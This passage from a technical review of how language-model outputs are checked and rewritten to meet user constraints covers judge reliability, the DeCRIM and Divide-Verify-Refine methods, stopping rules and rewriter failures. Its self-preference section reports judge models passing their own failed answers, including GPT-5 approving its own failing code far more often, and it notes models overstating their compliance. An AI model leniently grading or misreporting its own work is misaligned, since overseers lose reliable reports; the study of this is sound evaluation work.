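The optimised prompt made the judge far stricter, which would help a weak model and harm a strong one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly found that models checking code against its requirements often rejected correct code, and that more elaborate prompts made this worse. The calculated results are only a guide, because Su and colleagues made their faulty texts by taking good ones and changing the instructions to conflict with them, and real faults may be easier or harder to find.

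Nearly all of the violations a strict checker flags can be false alarms. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) ran a strict automated check on a sample of 200 answers. When people reviewed the flagged violations, they found no clear ones. The checker had mostly flagged matters of style or vague constraints, such as a request to be concise.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its answers to IFEval requests using different kinds of feedback, then checked the results with a program. The drafts met 84% of single constraints. Revision raised this to 90% when the model received an exact list of the broken constraints, and to 87% when it was simply told to revise. Revision lowered it to 70% when the model received reports from a judge that had not seen the task.

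A judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that wasn't shown the task. Few people would deliberately hide the task, but a real system could easily leave out the constraints if they are in a developer's prompt or an earlier message. The checker therefore needs the structured list as much as the writing model does. In separate tests on texts with sources, telling the judge the requirements reduced false alarms the most.

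### How DeCRIM checks and rewrites

DeCRIM, the 2024 method that Ferraz and colleagues developed, shows how much refinement depends on the checker. The name stands for "Decompose, Critique and Refine", and the method has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft from the user's request, with a reminder to follow all the constraints.
2. A model splits the request into a list of constraints.
3. A judge, which Ferraz and colleagues call the critic, decides which constraints the draft breaks.
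4. If it breaks any, the original model receives the request, the draft and the judge's feedback, and rewrites the draft.

The last two steps repeat until the judge finds no faults or the system reaches ten rounds. The judge triggered a rewrite in only about a quarter of cases, so most drafts went to the user unchanged.

To test the method on real requests, Ferraz and colleagues built a dataset called RealInstruct. They took conversations that people had shared from AI assistants and kept only each user's first message. They removed messages that were not in English, asked for code or had no constraints. GPT-4 then split each remaining request into a task, its context and a list of constraints. People checked the 302 requests in the test set, which contain 1,055 constraints. The team used another 842 requests, which nobody checked by hand, to train judges.

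Programs could not check most of these constraints, so the researchers needed to know which judge to trust. They built a second dataset, EvalJudge, from 982 constraints and the answers of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Two groups of crowd workers and the researchers labelled each constraint as met or not met. The researchers reviewed the cases where the labels or the strongest judges disagreed, then treated the final labels as correct.

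The answers met 81% of the constraints, so a judge that labeled every constraint "met" would be 81% accurate. Ferraz and colleagues therefore used F1, a score that is high only if a judge finds most cases of a given kind and is usually right when it reports one. They calculated F1 separately for met and unmet constraints and averaged the two scores.

| Judge | Average F1 | F1 for unmet constraints |
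|---|---|---|
| First group of crowd workers | 85.1 | 75.9 |
| Second group of crowd workers | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one constraint at a time | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all constraints at once | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B, trained as a judge | 63.3 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.7 | 21.9 |
| Always decides "met" | 44.9 | 0.0 |

All the models in the table wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. GPT-4-Turbo came close to the second group of crowd workers, but Mistral found few of the unmet constraints. Ferraz and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's reasoning and verdicts on the 842 extra requests. This closed less than half of the gap to GPT-4-Turbo.

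The task was hard even for people. The two groups of crowd workers agreed with each other only moderately, so no judge could agree with every reasonable interpretation of these constraints.

### DeCRIM's results by judge

In the main experiment, Mistral 7B wrote and rewrote all the answers, while the researchers varied the judge and the source of the constraint list. The table shows the share of requests for which the answer met every constraint. A "verified" list is the correct list that comes with the dataset.

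| List of constraints | Judge | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | None | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral's own | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral's own | Trained Mistral | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Verified | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Verified | Trained Mistral | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Verified | GPT-4-Turbo (RealInstruct) or a program (IFEval) | 93.7% | 80.4% |

Self-criticism didn't help on RealInstruct. The score fell by 1.6 points, or five requests out of 302, which could be chance. The trained judge gained 11 requests, enough to pass GPT-4's unrefined score of 78.8%. A better list also helped, but less than a better judge. The rewriter stayed the same throughout, so the jump to 93.7% suggests that Mistral could fix most of its faults once the feedback identified them.

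The model that judges the answers also has to suit the model that writes them. When Vicuna wrote the answers and the trained Mistral judged them with a verified list, compliance fell from 57.6% to 57.0%. Mistral's feedback was probably too weak, since many of Vicuna's drafts needed repair and compliance reached 91.7% with feedback from GPT-4-Turbo.

Ferraz and colleagues also tried discarding each faulty draft and generating a new answer instead of rewriting. With verified lists and Mistral as its own judge, regenerating scored 76.5% on RealInstruct and rewriting scored 78.5%. With GPT-4-Turbo's feedback, the two methods did about equally well. Rewriting therefore seems to work better than regenerating when the judge is weak.

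These scores are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best of up to ten rounds, and a working system could not identify that round in advance. The best realistic judge also needed fine-tuning, so its gain is evidence for refinement combined with training, although the training changed the judge and not the model that wrote the answers.

Revision sometimes improved compliance but lowered quality. Ferraz and colleagues had another judge, Prometheus-2, compare each revised answer with its draft for overall quality. With Mistral's own list and the trained judge, Prometheus-2 rated the revision better in 37.1% of RealInstruct cases and the draft better in 22.0%. On IFEval, it rated the draft better more often, by 29.5% to 17.1%. The draft also won more often, by 30.6% to 20.4%, when an accurate program supplied the feedback, so bad feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Ferraz and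 colleagues point out that IFEval's constraints are difficult and sometimes impossible, and that repeated revisions can harm an answer.

### Scoring with the judge that gave the feedback

The 93.7% on RealInstruct has a more serious problem, because GPT-4-Turbo both gave the feedback and scored the final answers. If it wrongly passes a draft, the rewriting stops and the same error counts as a success. If it wrongly rejects a good draft, Mistral rewrites it until it passes, and the score counts that as an improvement. The result shows how well Mistral can pass GPT-4-Turbo's checks, which is not quite the same as satisfying the user.

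The same problem affects the trained judge to a lesser degree, because it had learned to imitate GPT-4-Turbo. Using it raised scores by 3.7 points on RealInstruct, where GPT-4-Turbo did the scoring, but by 0.7 on IFEval, where a program did. Ferraz and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference: IFEval's artificial constraints are unlike the judge's training data. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

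Using one program for both feedback and scoring is less of a problem. A word counter gives the true number of words both times, so the score doesn't repeat a mistaken judgment from the feedback. Using the same program twice would still hide any flaw in it, such as rejecting "March 14".

For constraints that need a judge model, people should score at least a sample of the final answers. Scoring with a different judge model helps less than it might seem, because models make many of the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers used in training, cites a finding that nine leading judges together provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

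### How reliable judges are now

Newer judges are better, but they still have trouble with unmet constraints. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 decisions about single constraints. They discarded every constraint on which four judge models immediately agreed. They put the cases the judges agreed on after a closer look into an easy set and the remaining disputes into a hard set.

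On the hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%, but o3's score is probably too high because it was one of the two models that set the correct answers for this set. Human checkers agreed with 85% of a sample of labels from both sets, which also makes the differences among the top scores less reliable.

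On the easy set, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 82%, close to GPT-4o's 84%. In 2024, Ferraz and colleagues had found open models of about that size almost useless as judges. Training can improve judges further. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) describes a model trained, much like DeCRIM's judge, to check answers against a list of constraints. That model did better than o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro on four tests of judging.

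How a system uses a judge matters as much as the choice of model. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the whole list at once without reasoning, it scored 63%. Reasoning first raised the score to 70%, judging one constraint at a time without reasoning raised it to 75%, and doing both raised it to 82%. The most accurate method needs a separate call for every constraint, so it makes sense to save it for constraints that a program cannot check.

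Judges can also disagree widely about the same answers. In one test, three judges gave one model's answers scores from 55% to 80% when they checked the whole list of constraints at once without reasoning. When they reasoned about one constraint at a time, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 653 constraints that people had labelled as met, partly met or not met. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct label most often, in 85.8% of cases, but always answering "met" would have been correct in 85.0%. The judges did much better than this baseline on the other two labels, but they were less reliable on unmet constraints than on met ones, and they often passed constraints that were only partly met.

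A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same answers, with the models' normal randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning on, changed its verdict at least once on 5% of the constraints, GPT-5.2 on 15%, and the small open model Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. A system that checks several times and accepts the first "met" may therefore pass an answer by luck.

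### When a model judges its own answers

A strong model is a better judge of its own work than Mistral 7B was, but it may still be too lenient. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of their own and each other's answers. On IFEval, where programs provided the correct verdicts, it measured how often each judge passed constraints that an answer had broken.

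All but one of the judges passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. The difference was statistically clear only for Qwen 3 235B, which was 30% more likely to pass its own failures, and Gemma 3 27B, which was 8% more likely. GPT-5 was 47% more likely, but it had so few failures that the true difference could be zero.

The effect was much larger when models judged whether code would pass a set of tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Strong models make subtler mistakes, which could explain part of this, but the ratio stayed well above one in most comparisons between answers of similar difficulty.

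More reasoning made judges more accurate but not fairer. In a test that set the amount of reasoning explicitly, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%. But the model went from showing no bias to being about 60% more likely to pass its own failed answers than those of other models, because its ability to catch faults improved less on its own answers.

A judge from another developer avoids this bias, and a panel of judges can reduce it. When five models from different developers voted on the code answers, GPT-5's failures were about four times as likely to pass as those of unrelated models, down from 20 times. On IFEval, the panel's effect was too small to be sure of. Voting can only remove errors that the judges don't share, and Pombal and colleagues found that the five judges often marked the same broken constraints as met.

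## Rewriting the answer

After the checker reports the faults in a draft, a rewriter has to correct them without making the rest of the answer worse. The rewriter is often the same model that wrote the draft, given a new prompt.

### What the rewriter receives

For the refund email, the prompt could have five parts:

| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The worker's message and the background to the late payment | Keeps the rewriter on the task |
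| Draft | The 90-word email | Provides a text to edit |
| List of constraints | The four entries in force | Shows what a repair must not break |
| Violations | "90 words, 10 too many" and "five commas", with their positions | Shows what to change |
| Instruction to keep the rest | "Change only what these corrections need" | Discourages needless changes |

The list includes constraints from earlier messages as well as those in the request. By the tenth email of the day, for example, the ban on commas is in an earlier message.

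A revision prompt in *RLVF* (2024), a paper on teaching models from feedback in words, requires the new response to keep everything important from the old one. But *Divide-Verify-Refine* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives its rewriter no such instruction.

### The refund email after one rewrite

The rewriter might return this version:

> Hi there, and thank you for your patience. I'm sorry your refund is late. I know how frustrating it is to wait for your own money. It's on its way and will reach your account by 14 March. You don't need to do anything before then. If it hasn't arrived by that date, you can reply to this email and I'll gladly look into it.

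The system then runs all four checks again:

| Constraint | Draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | Not met: 90 words | Met: 72 words |
| No commas | Not met: five commas | Met: no commas |
| Gives the date 14 March | Met | Met |
| Friendly tone | Met | Met: still greets the customer, apologises and offers help |

The last two checks are necessary because a repair can break a constraint that the draft met. For example, the rewriter could have shortened the email by deleting the sentence with the date.

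Fixing one problem can also undo an earlier fix. Suppose the rewriter first shortens the email by deleting the sentence that begins "Once again", which leaves 79 words and four commas. The rewriter then removes the commas by writing "Hi there and thank you" and "by that date then you can reply". This adds two words, bringing the email to 81, one over the limit.

### One fault at a time or all together

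Removing the commas before shortening the email would probably have avoided this problem. Naming both faults in one prompt might also have avoided it, and it needs fewer calls to the model. But repairing one fault at a time gives the rewriter a simpler job, and the system can show it examples of that particular repair.

*Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the combined approach on more than 700 Chinese-language requests. After each answer, the model received a list of all the requirements it had missed and answered the original question again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met every requirement in 35.9% of requests at the first attempt, 57.3% at the second and 66.1% at the third. GPT-4o went from 31.2% to 45.3% and then 53.1%. At the third attempt, GPT-4o still met only 58.9% of the word-count requirements.

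In this test, the model could see its old answer while writing a new one. A rewriter can also edit the draft directly, which suits local faults such as unwanted commas because most sentences can stay unchanged. Starting again makes more sense when the fault affects the whole text, such as an answer in the wrong language. In the DeCRIM experiments, rewriting beat regenerating only when the judge was weak.

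A program can make some repairs without a model. It can put a text into lower case, wrap it in quotation marks or add a required closing sentence, with no risk of changing anything else.

### How Divide-Verify-Refine works

Divide-Verify-Refine (DVR) repairs one fault at a time, with programs as its main checkers. It has four steps:

1. The model splits the request into single constraints. For each one, it picks a checking tool from a set of 21 and fills in the settings, such as "4" for a request for four bullet points.
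2. The model writes a draft, and the tools check it. A tool that finds a fault returns a directed message, for example that the answer has two bullet points and needs two more.
3. The rewriter receives the request, the draft, one broken constraint and the tool's message. It also sees up to eight past repairs of the same type of constraint.
4. If the new version passes the tool for that constraint, it replaces the draft, and the system stores the repair as an example for later requests. If it fails, the system discards it.

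The checks and rewrites continue until every tool passes the answer or five attempts in a row fail.

With the store of past repairs, developers don't have to write examples for every type of constraint. Shortening a text and adding a keyword require different changes, so one fixed set of examples suits neither very well. *ConstraintLLM* (2025) applies the same idea to code for scheduling and similar problems by retrieving a past error with its correction and showing both to the model.

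### Results from one to six constraints

Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 6,000 requests, with 1,000 for each number of constraints from one to six. Programs could check all 21 types of constraint. The table shows the share of requests for which the answer met every constraint when DVR began with an empty store.

| Constraints per request | Llama 3.1 8B, draft | Llama 3.1 8B, DVR | Mistral 7B, draft | Mistral 7B, DVR |
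|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 94.5% | 77.0% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 87.9% | 55.3% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 78.4% | 34.1% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 69.5% | 19.9% | 49.3% |
| 5 | 35.6% | 60.9% | 12.4% | 35.8% |
| 6 | 25.3% | 49.2% | 6.3% | 23.6% |

With six constraints, DVR nearly doubled Llama's score and almost quadrupled Mistral's. If constraints failed independently, raising the success rate on each one from about 80% to 89% would be enough to produce Llama's gain.

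Filling the store beforehand with repairs from 6,000 other requests made little difference. With six constraints, Llama scored 49.6% and Mistral 23.4%. The store evidently filled fast enough during the test, but a tool that handles a few requests a day would take much longer to collect useful examples.

DVR also raised Llama 3.1 8B above GPT-4-Turbo, which met all six constraints in 42.6% of requests. The comparison gave DVR an advantage, because Llama's prompts included five example answers and GPT-4-Turbo's had none. Llama's drafts met all six constraints in 25.3% of requests with the examples and 6.3% without them.

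### How much of the gain comes from rewriting

Some of DVR's gain could come from making several attempts, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling of five answers per request. They also adapted two earlier methods, ReAct and CRITIC, to use the same tools with less informative feedback. The table gives the results for requests with six constraints.

| Method | What the rewriter learns | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
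|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | No rewriting | 25.3% | 35.9% | 6.3% |
| Repeated sampling | No rewriting | 36.3% | 50.7% | 6.8% |
| ReAct | The answer failed | 37.2% | 52.1% | 10.7% |
| CRITIC | Which constraint failed | 43.2% | 61.3% | 18.1% |
| DVR | What to change, with past repairs | 49.2% | 63.1% | 23.6% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, repeated sampling produced 11.0 of the 23.9 points that DVR gained, so a little over half of the gain came from rewriting. For the 70B model, rewriting accounted for a little under half. Mistral gained almost nothing from repeated sampling, so nearly all of its improvement came from rewriting. A model that rarely meets six constraints at once produces few good answers to choose from, but it can still fix an answer one constraint at a time.

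Telling the Llama models only that an answer had failed helped little more than repeated sampling did. Naming the broken constraint helped much more. DVR's further lead over CRITIC comes from both directed messages and past repairs. When Zhang and colleagues removed either one, the gains shrank on all three small models they tried.

The limit of five trials doesn't hold every method to the same number of rewrites, because DVR resets its counter after each successful repair. Six faults could take 30 rewrites, or more if one repair causes another fault. Even so, DVR took about as long as the other methods that make repeated attempts. On 20 requests with six constraints, Mistral needed an average of 32.3 seconds for repeated sampling, 33.9 for DVR and 38.0 for CRITIC, compared with 5.9 for a single draft. Extra computing therefore probably doesn't explain DVR's lead, although 20 requests to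 one model are a small sample.

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that large gains require a sound outside checker, no matter how detailed the criticism is. DVR's results are compatible with that finding. ReAct, CRITIC and DVR all had sound checkers in this test, and more detailed criticism helped only with those checkers in place.

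The format of the feedback also matters. In a test on 60 requests for texts of an exact length, Jiang and colleagues gave three small models the same correct feedback in different forms. Llama 3.1 8B's final success rate was 83.3% with the standard wording and 65.0% with a structured version, which also did worse with the other two models. The rewriter may work better from a plain sentence, although a structured list is useful for keeping track of constraints.

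### Which constraints rewriting repairs

The next table shows the share of single constraints met, by type, with a store that Zhang and colleagues had filled beforehand.

| Type of constraint | Mistral 7B, draft | Mistral 7B, DVR | Llama 3.1 8B, draft | Llama 3.1 8B, DVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 24.3% | 72.9% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Length | 50.4% | 73.2% | 68.6% | 83.6% |
| Language of the answer | 69.1% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 89.8% |
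| Format, such as bullet points | 69.6% | 80.7% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| Capital or lower-case letters | 70.1% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 90.7% |
| Keywords | 76.0% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 88.8% |
| Postscripts and placeholders | 76.4% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| Set ending or quotation marks | 81.3% | 90.4% | 84.1% | 91.9% |

Mistral's largest gain was on commas, where the tool lists the words on either side of each comma, so the rewriter has an exact place to edit. For length, the tool can give the number of words to remove, but the rewriter still has to choose which ones. Even after DVR, Llama broke more length constraints than any other kind.

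DVR can also use trained classifiers, small models that sort texts into categories, to check topic and sentiment. On 500 requests with one topic constraint and one sentiment constraint each, DVR raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 68.6% to 94.6%, while repeated sampling raised it to 81.4%. Sentiment is only a rough substitute for the refund email's friendly tone, because a cheerful email can still be rude.

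### When a tool is wrong or missing

DVR needs outside tools because its models could barely check their own answers. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged whether an answer met a given constraint 53% to 57% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. More recently, *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models overstate how well their code follows constraints.

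Choosing a tool to check a constraint is easier for a model than checking the constraint itself. About 95% of the tools that Llama 3.1 8B chose were correct, but it missed 12.5% of the tools it needed and picked exactly the right set for only 62% of requests. Each missing tool leaves a constraint unchecked, so DVR never repairs answers that violate it. The 70B model picked the right set for 86% of requests.

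GPT-4o wrote the tools as short Python programs, and 20 of the 21 worked. The other, which looked for a title, failed when the title was blank. When Zhang and colleagues added invented tools to bring the collection to 2,000, Llama 3.1 8B still chose correctly for 91.7% of constraints.

Researchers added errors to the word and sentence counters to test how a faulty tool would affect compliance. For limits of 10 to 100 words, an accurate counter raised compliance from 68.2% to 88.0%, and one that was always off by 20 words still raised it to 82.7%. Sentence limits left less room for error because they ranged from only three to five sentences. An accurate counter raised compliance from 56.3% in the drafts to 74.5%, but one that was always off by four sentences left it almost unchanged at 56.5%.

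A constraint with no suitable tool is a bigger problem. DVR's selection prompt tells the model that one of the 21 categories always fits, so a request for a friendly tone would get the wrong tool or none. The categories come from IFEval and cover few of the constraints in real chat requests. Many of the others would need a judge, and DVR's results don't show how well its repairs would work with a judge's less reliable feedback.

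### Rewriting with newer models

DVR's models date from 2024, but newer models also show large gains when told exactly what is wrong with an answer. Jiang and colleagues reported every fault to the models and measured the effect of a single rewrite. On requests that required certain words, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 71.9% to 91.3% and Claude Opus 5's from 52.9% to 64.8%. On exact word counts, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 5.2% to 32.4%, and further rewrites brought larger gains.

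A different model may rewrite a draft better than the model that wrote it. Jiang and colleagues gave 240 drafts by Qwen3 14B to both Qwen3 14B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Within eight rewrites, Llama reached the exact length with the required words in 84.6% of cases, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting on 1,000 difficult problems in law, mathematics and other fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met them all. The table shows pass rates before and after one rewrite.

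| Model | First answer | Rewrite without feedback | Rewrite with the failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.9% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 28.3% | 64.8% |

The models could improve their answers when given criticism, but could not come up with the criticism themselves. When they received only half of the checklist items, they fixed those and had trouble with the rest.

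Gains would usually be smaller for a user's constraints, which are normally in the prompt from the start. Here, the models were not given the checklist until after they had written their first answers, and most of its items came from reference solutions, so naming a failed item could reveal part of the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 70.7% when it was given the whole checklist, without being told which items it had failed. GPT-4.1 gave the feedback and also scored the results, as GPT-4-Turbo had done for DeCRIM.

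In programming, *ContextCov* (2026) turned the rules in a project's instruction files into programs that checked an AI agent's code as the agent worked. The final code had no violations in 88.3% of cases, compared with 67.0% when the agent received no feedback and 50.3% when it received criticism from a language model. As in DVR, feedback from a program helped, but the language model's criticism was unreliable and led to worse results than no feedback.

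### Damage to the rest of the answer

A rewrite that fixes one constraint can come close to breaking another, as in one of DVR's examples. The request was for a text about music with fewer than five sentences and at least three placeholders, such as "[name]". The draft had six sentences and four placeholders. The rewriter joined two sentences and deleted another, which contained a placeholder. The result met both constraints, but it would have failed the second if the request had required at least four placeholders.

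DVR would have accepted the repair anyway, because it checks only the targeted constraint before replacing the draft. In the next round, it would find the new fault and try to fix it. If that repair restored the first fault, the two faults could alternate indefinitely, since each success resets the counter.

The risk is greater when constraints depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of four bullet points with two sentences each, though their test set excludes requests of this kind. If the draft has only three bullet points, the rewriter has to add one with exactly two sentences, but a message that mentions only the number of bullet points would omit the two-sentence requirement.

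A rewrite can also drop content without breaking any constraint. The music text lost its sentence about emerging artists, and no tool checked for that. Zhang and colleagues found that DVR hardly changed readability, coherence or perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. But none of these measures compares the rewrite with the draft, so a fluent rewrite that had lost a fact could score just as well.

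Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to notice. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had models edit documents repeatedly and measured the damage. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage with the weaker models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% with Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, which mostly altered content. In the refund email, a rewriter might change "will reach your account by 14 March" to "will leave our account by 14 March". This is just as short and friendly and contains the right date, but it makes a different promise. A judge would have to compare the two versions to notice.

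A simple safeguard is to accept a rewrite only if it fixes at least one fault, breaks no constraint that the previous version met and keeps the facts. This rule would reject the 81-word refund email, and the next prompt could mention both the commas and the word limit. If every attempt still fixes one constraint but breaks another, the system can use the priorities in the list. The refund email's tone is only "preferred", so a slightly curt email of 80 words would be better than a warm one of 85.

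## How many rounds to allow, and why correct feedback can fail

The system can check each rewrite and try again if it still breaks a constraint. Many systems repeat this a fixed number of times and return whatever they wrote last, as *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out. This can waste rounds on answers that are already good, and the last version may be worse than an earlier one.

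### When to stop

A system should stop rewriting when one of three things happens:

- The answer passes every check.
- The rewriter returns a version it has already written.
- The system has used up its budget of rounds.

In the last two cases, the system should return the best version so far and tell the user which constraints it still breaks.

Counting broken constraints isn't always enough to find the best version. The 79-word refund email still had four commas and the 81-word one had none, so each broke one constraint. The system can then compare how badly each constraint was broken, and most users would probably mind one extra word less than four commas.

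*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests stopping earlier, once the changes between versions stay small for several rounds. That suits general polishing but is risky for constraints that a program checks by counting, because a change as small as deleting one word would make the 81-word email pass.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends another attempt only when an outside observation, such as a failed test, has changed the evidence. Even then, it advises limiting the number of rounds, since each rewrite can create a new fault for the next check to find.

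### Weighing another round against its cost

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when another round stops being worth its cost. Their system scores each answer from 0 to 1 and keeps the best one. If a perfect answer is worth *β* and a round costs *c*, the system should stop as soon as

*β* × (expected gain in the best score from one more round) ≤ *c*.

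Looking one round ahead is enough to decide whether to stop if the expected gain from another round shrinks as the best score rises. The best score never falls, so once another round isn't worth running, no later round will be.

The researchers fitted this rule to three small commercial models on 50 programming tasks, scoring the code on speed and low memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. On 50 new tasks, the rule gave better value than any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

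When the constraint is pass or fail, later rounds can help as much as early ones. Jiang and colleagues asked seven larger models for texts of an exact length. For every model, a round was at least as likely to fix a failing text in the fifth and sixth rounds as in the first two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance rose from 29% in the first round to 75% in the fourth. Early rewrites probably bring the text close to the target length and later ones reach it, so a system that stopped after one failed rewrite would lose most of these successes.

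### What happens when the feedback is always right

When refinement fails, the problem may lie in either the checker or the rewriter. Jiang and colleagues ruled out the checker by using the same programs to report every remaining error and to score the answers. They gave 19 models up to eight rounds on the exact-length, required-word and sentence-count requests described earlier. They took the constraints from human-written texts, so every request should have been possible to meet.

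The table lists ten of the models and the share of requests for which each met every constraint, in the draft and within eight rounds.

| Model | Exact word count, with some required words | Required words, some in fixed positions | Sentence count, with banned words or sentence-length limits | Average after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
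| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8% → 68.5% | 46.7% → 58.8% | 85.8% → 99.8% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% → 70.1% | 44.8% → 54.8% | 77.1% → 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% → 88.1% | 16.0% → 42.9% | 56.9% → 86.7% | 72.6% |
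| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

The two strongest models could fix almost any error that a program could describe. They almost never hit exact lengths in a draft, but with rewriting, exact lengths were no harder to meet than the other constraints. For users of these models, the quality of the feedback matters more than which model does the rewriting.

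For the other models, the choice of rewriter matters a lot, and a rewriter's size is a poor predictor of how well it does. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many weights, mainly because it was much better at exact lengths. The best rewriter also depends on the constraint. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 45 points on exact lengths but lost to it by 22.5 points on required words.

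The number of rounds can change the ranking too. On required words, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 97.3% after two rounds and Claude Opus 5 reached 74.0%, but after eight rounds they were one point apart. Extra rounds helped most with exact lengths, where DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 29 points between the fourth and eighth rounds. With sentence counts, no model gained more than four points after the fourth round.

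Allowing far more than eight rounds helped little. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs, all from small open models, for up to 32 rounds. Only 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 filled the model's context window before they finished.

### Why a rewriter misses the target

Worse drafts don't explain these differences, because Llama 3.1 8B also did better than Qwen3 14B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B when they all revised the same drafts. When the constraint was an exact length, Llama succeeded in 76% to 85% of cases, whichever model had written the drafts, while the other three succeeded in 8% to 34%.

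A second experiment measured single edits. The researchers took a fixed text and asked for a change of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words in either direction, then compared the requested change with the actual one. A perfect rewriter would add 20 words when the report asked for 20. The models missed in different ways:

- Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, although 21% of its edits left the text further from the target.
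- Qwen3 8B moved in the right direction 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged 50% of the time.
- Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it.
- Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for every request between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

The refund draft must be cut by ten words, so Qwen3 30B-A3B would probably return an email of the same length, even when given a correct report.

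Good single edits don't guarantee success. Gemma 2 9B's typical edits were close to the requested size in both directions, but its success rate on exact lengths was only 29.6%, where missing by two words counts as a failure.

Training accounts for some of these differences. Before Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, the model edited in the right direction only 31% of the time. Tülu models, which other developers trained from the same base model, reached 5% to 17% on exact lengths after eight rounds, compared with 79% for Meta's version. Training a model to write good answers may do little for its ability to correct them.

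Rewriters also ignore feedback about meaning. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models up to five attempts at tasks in coding, medicine and other fields, with feedback after each failure. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 of the rewrites, and 44% were labelled as addressing all of the feedback, 34% some and 22% none. Even rewrites that addressed all of it often failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous version had met.

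In one case, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs who had to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. Despite feedback to decline, it kept its argument about painting in all four rewrites and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. With the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal in its third attempt and passed in its fourth.

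### When the rewriter repeats itself

Many models that fail repeat an earlier version of their answer. Jiang and colleagues found word-for-word repeats in 85% of failed runs on exact lengths, 79% on required words and 90% on sentence counts. In each category, about half or more of the failed runs ended with three identical versions in a row. Other runs went back and forth between a few versions.

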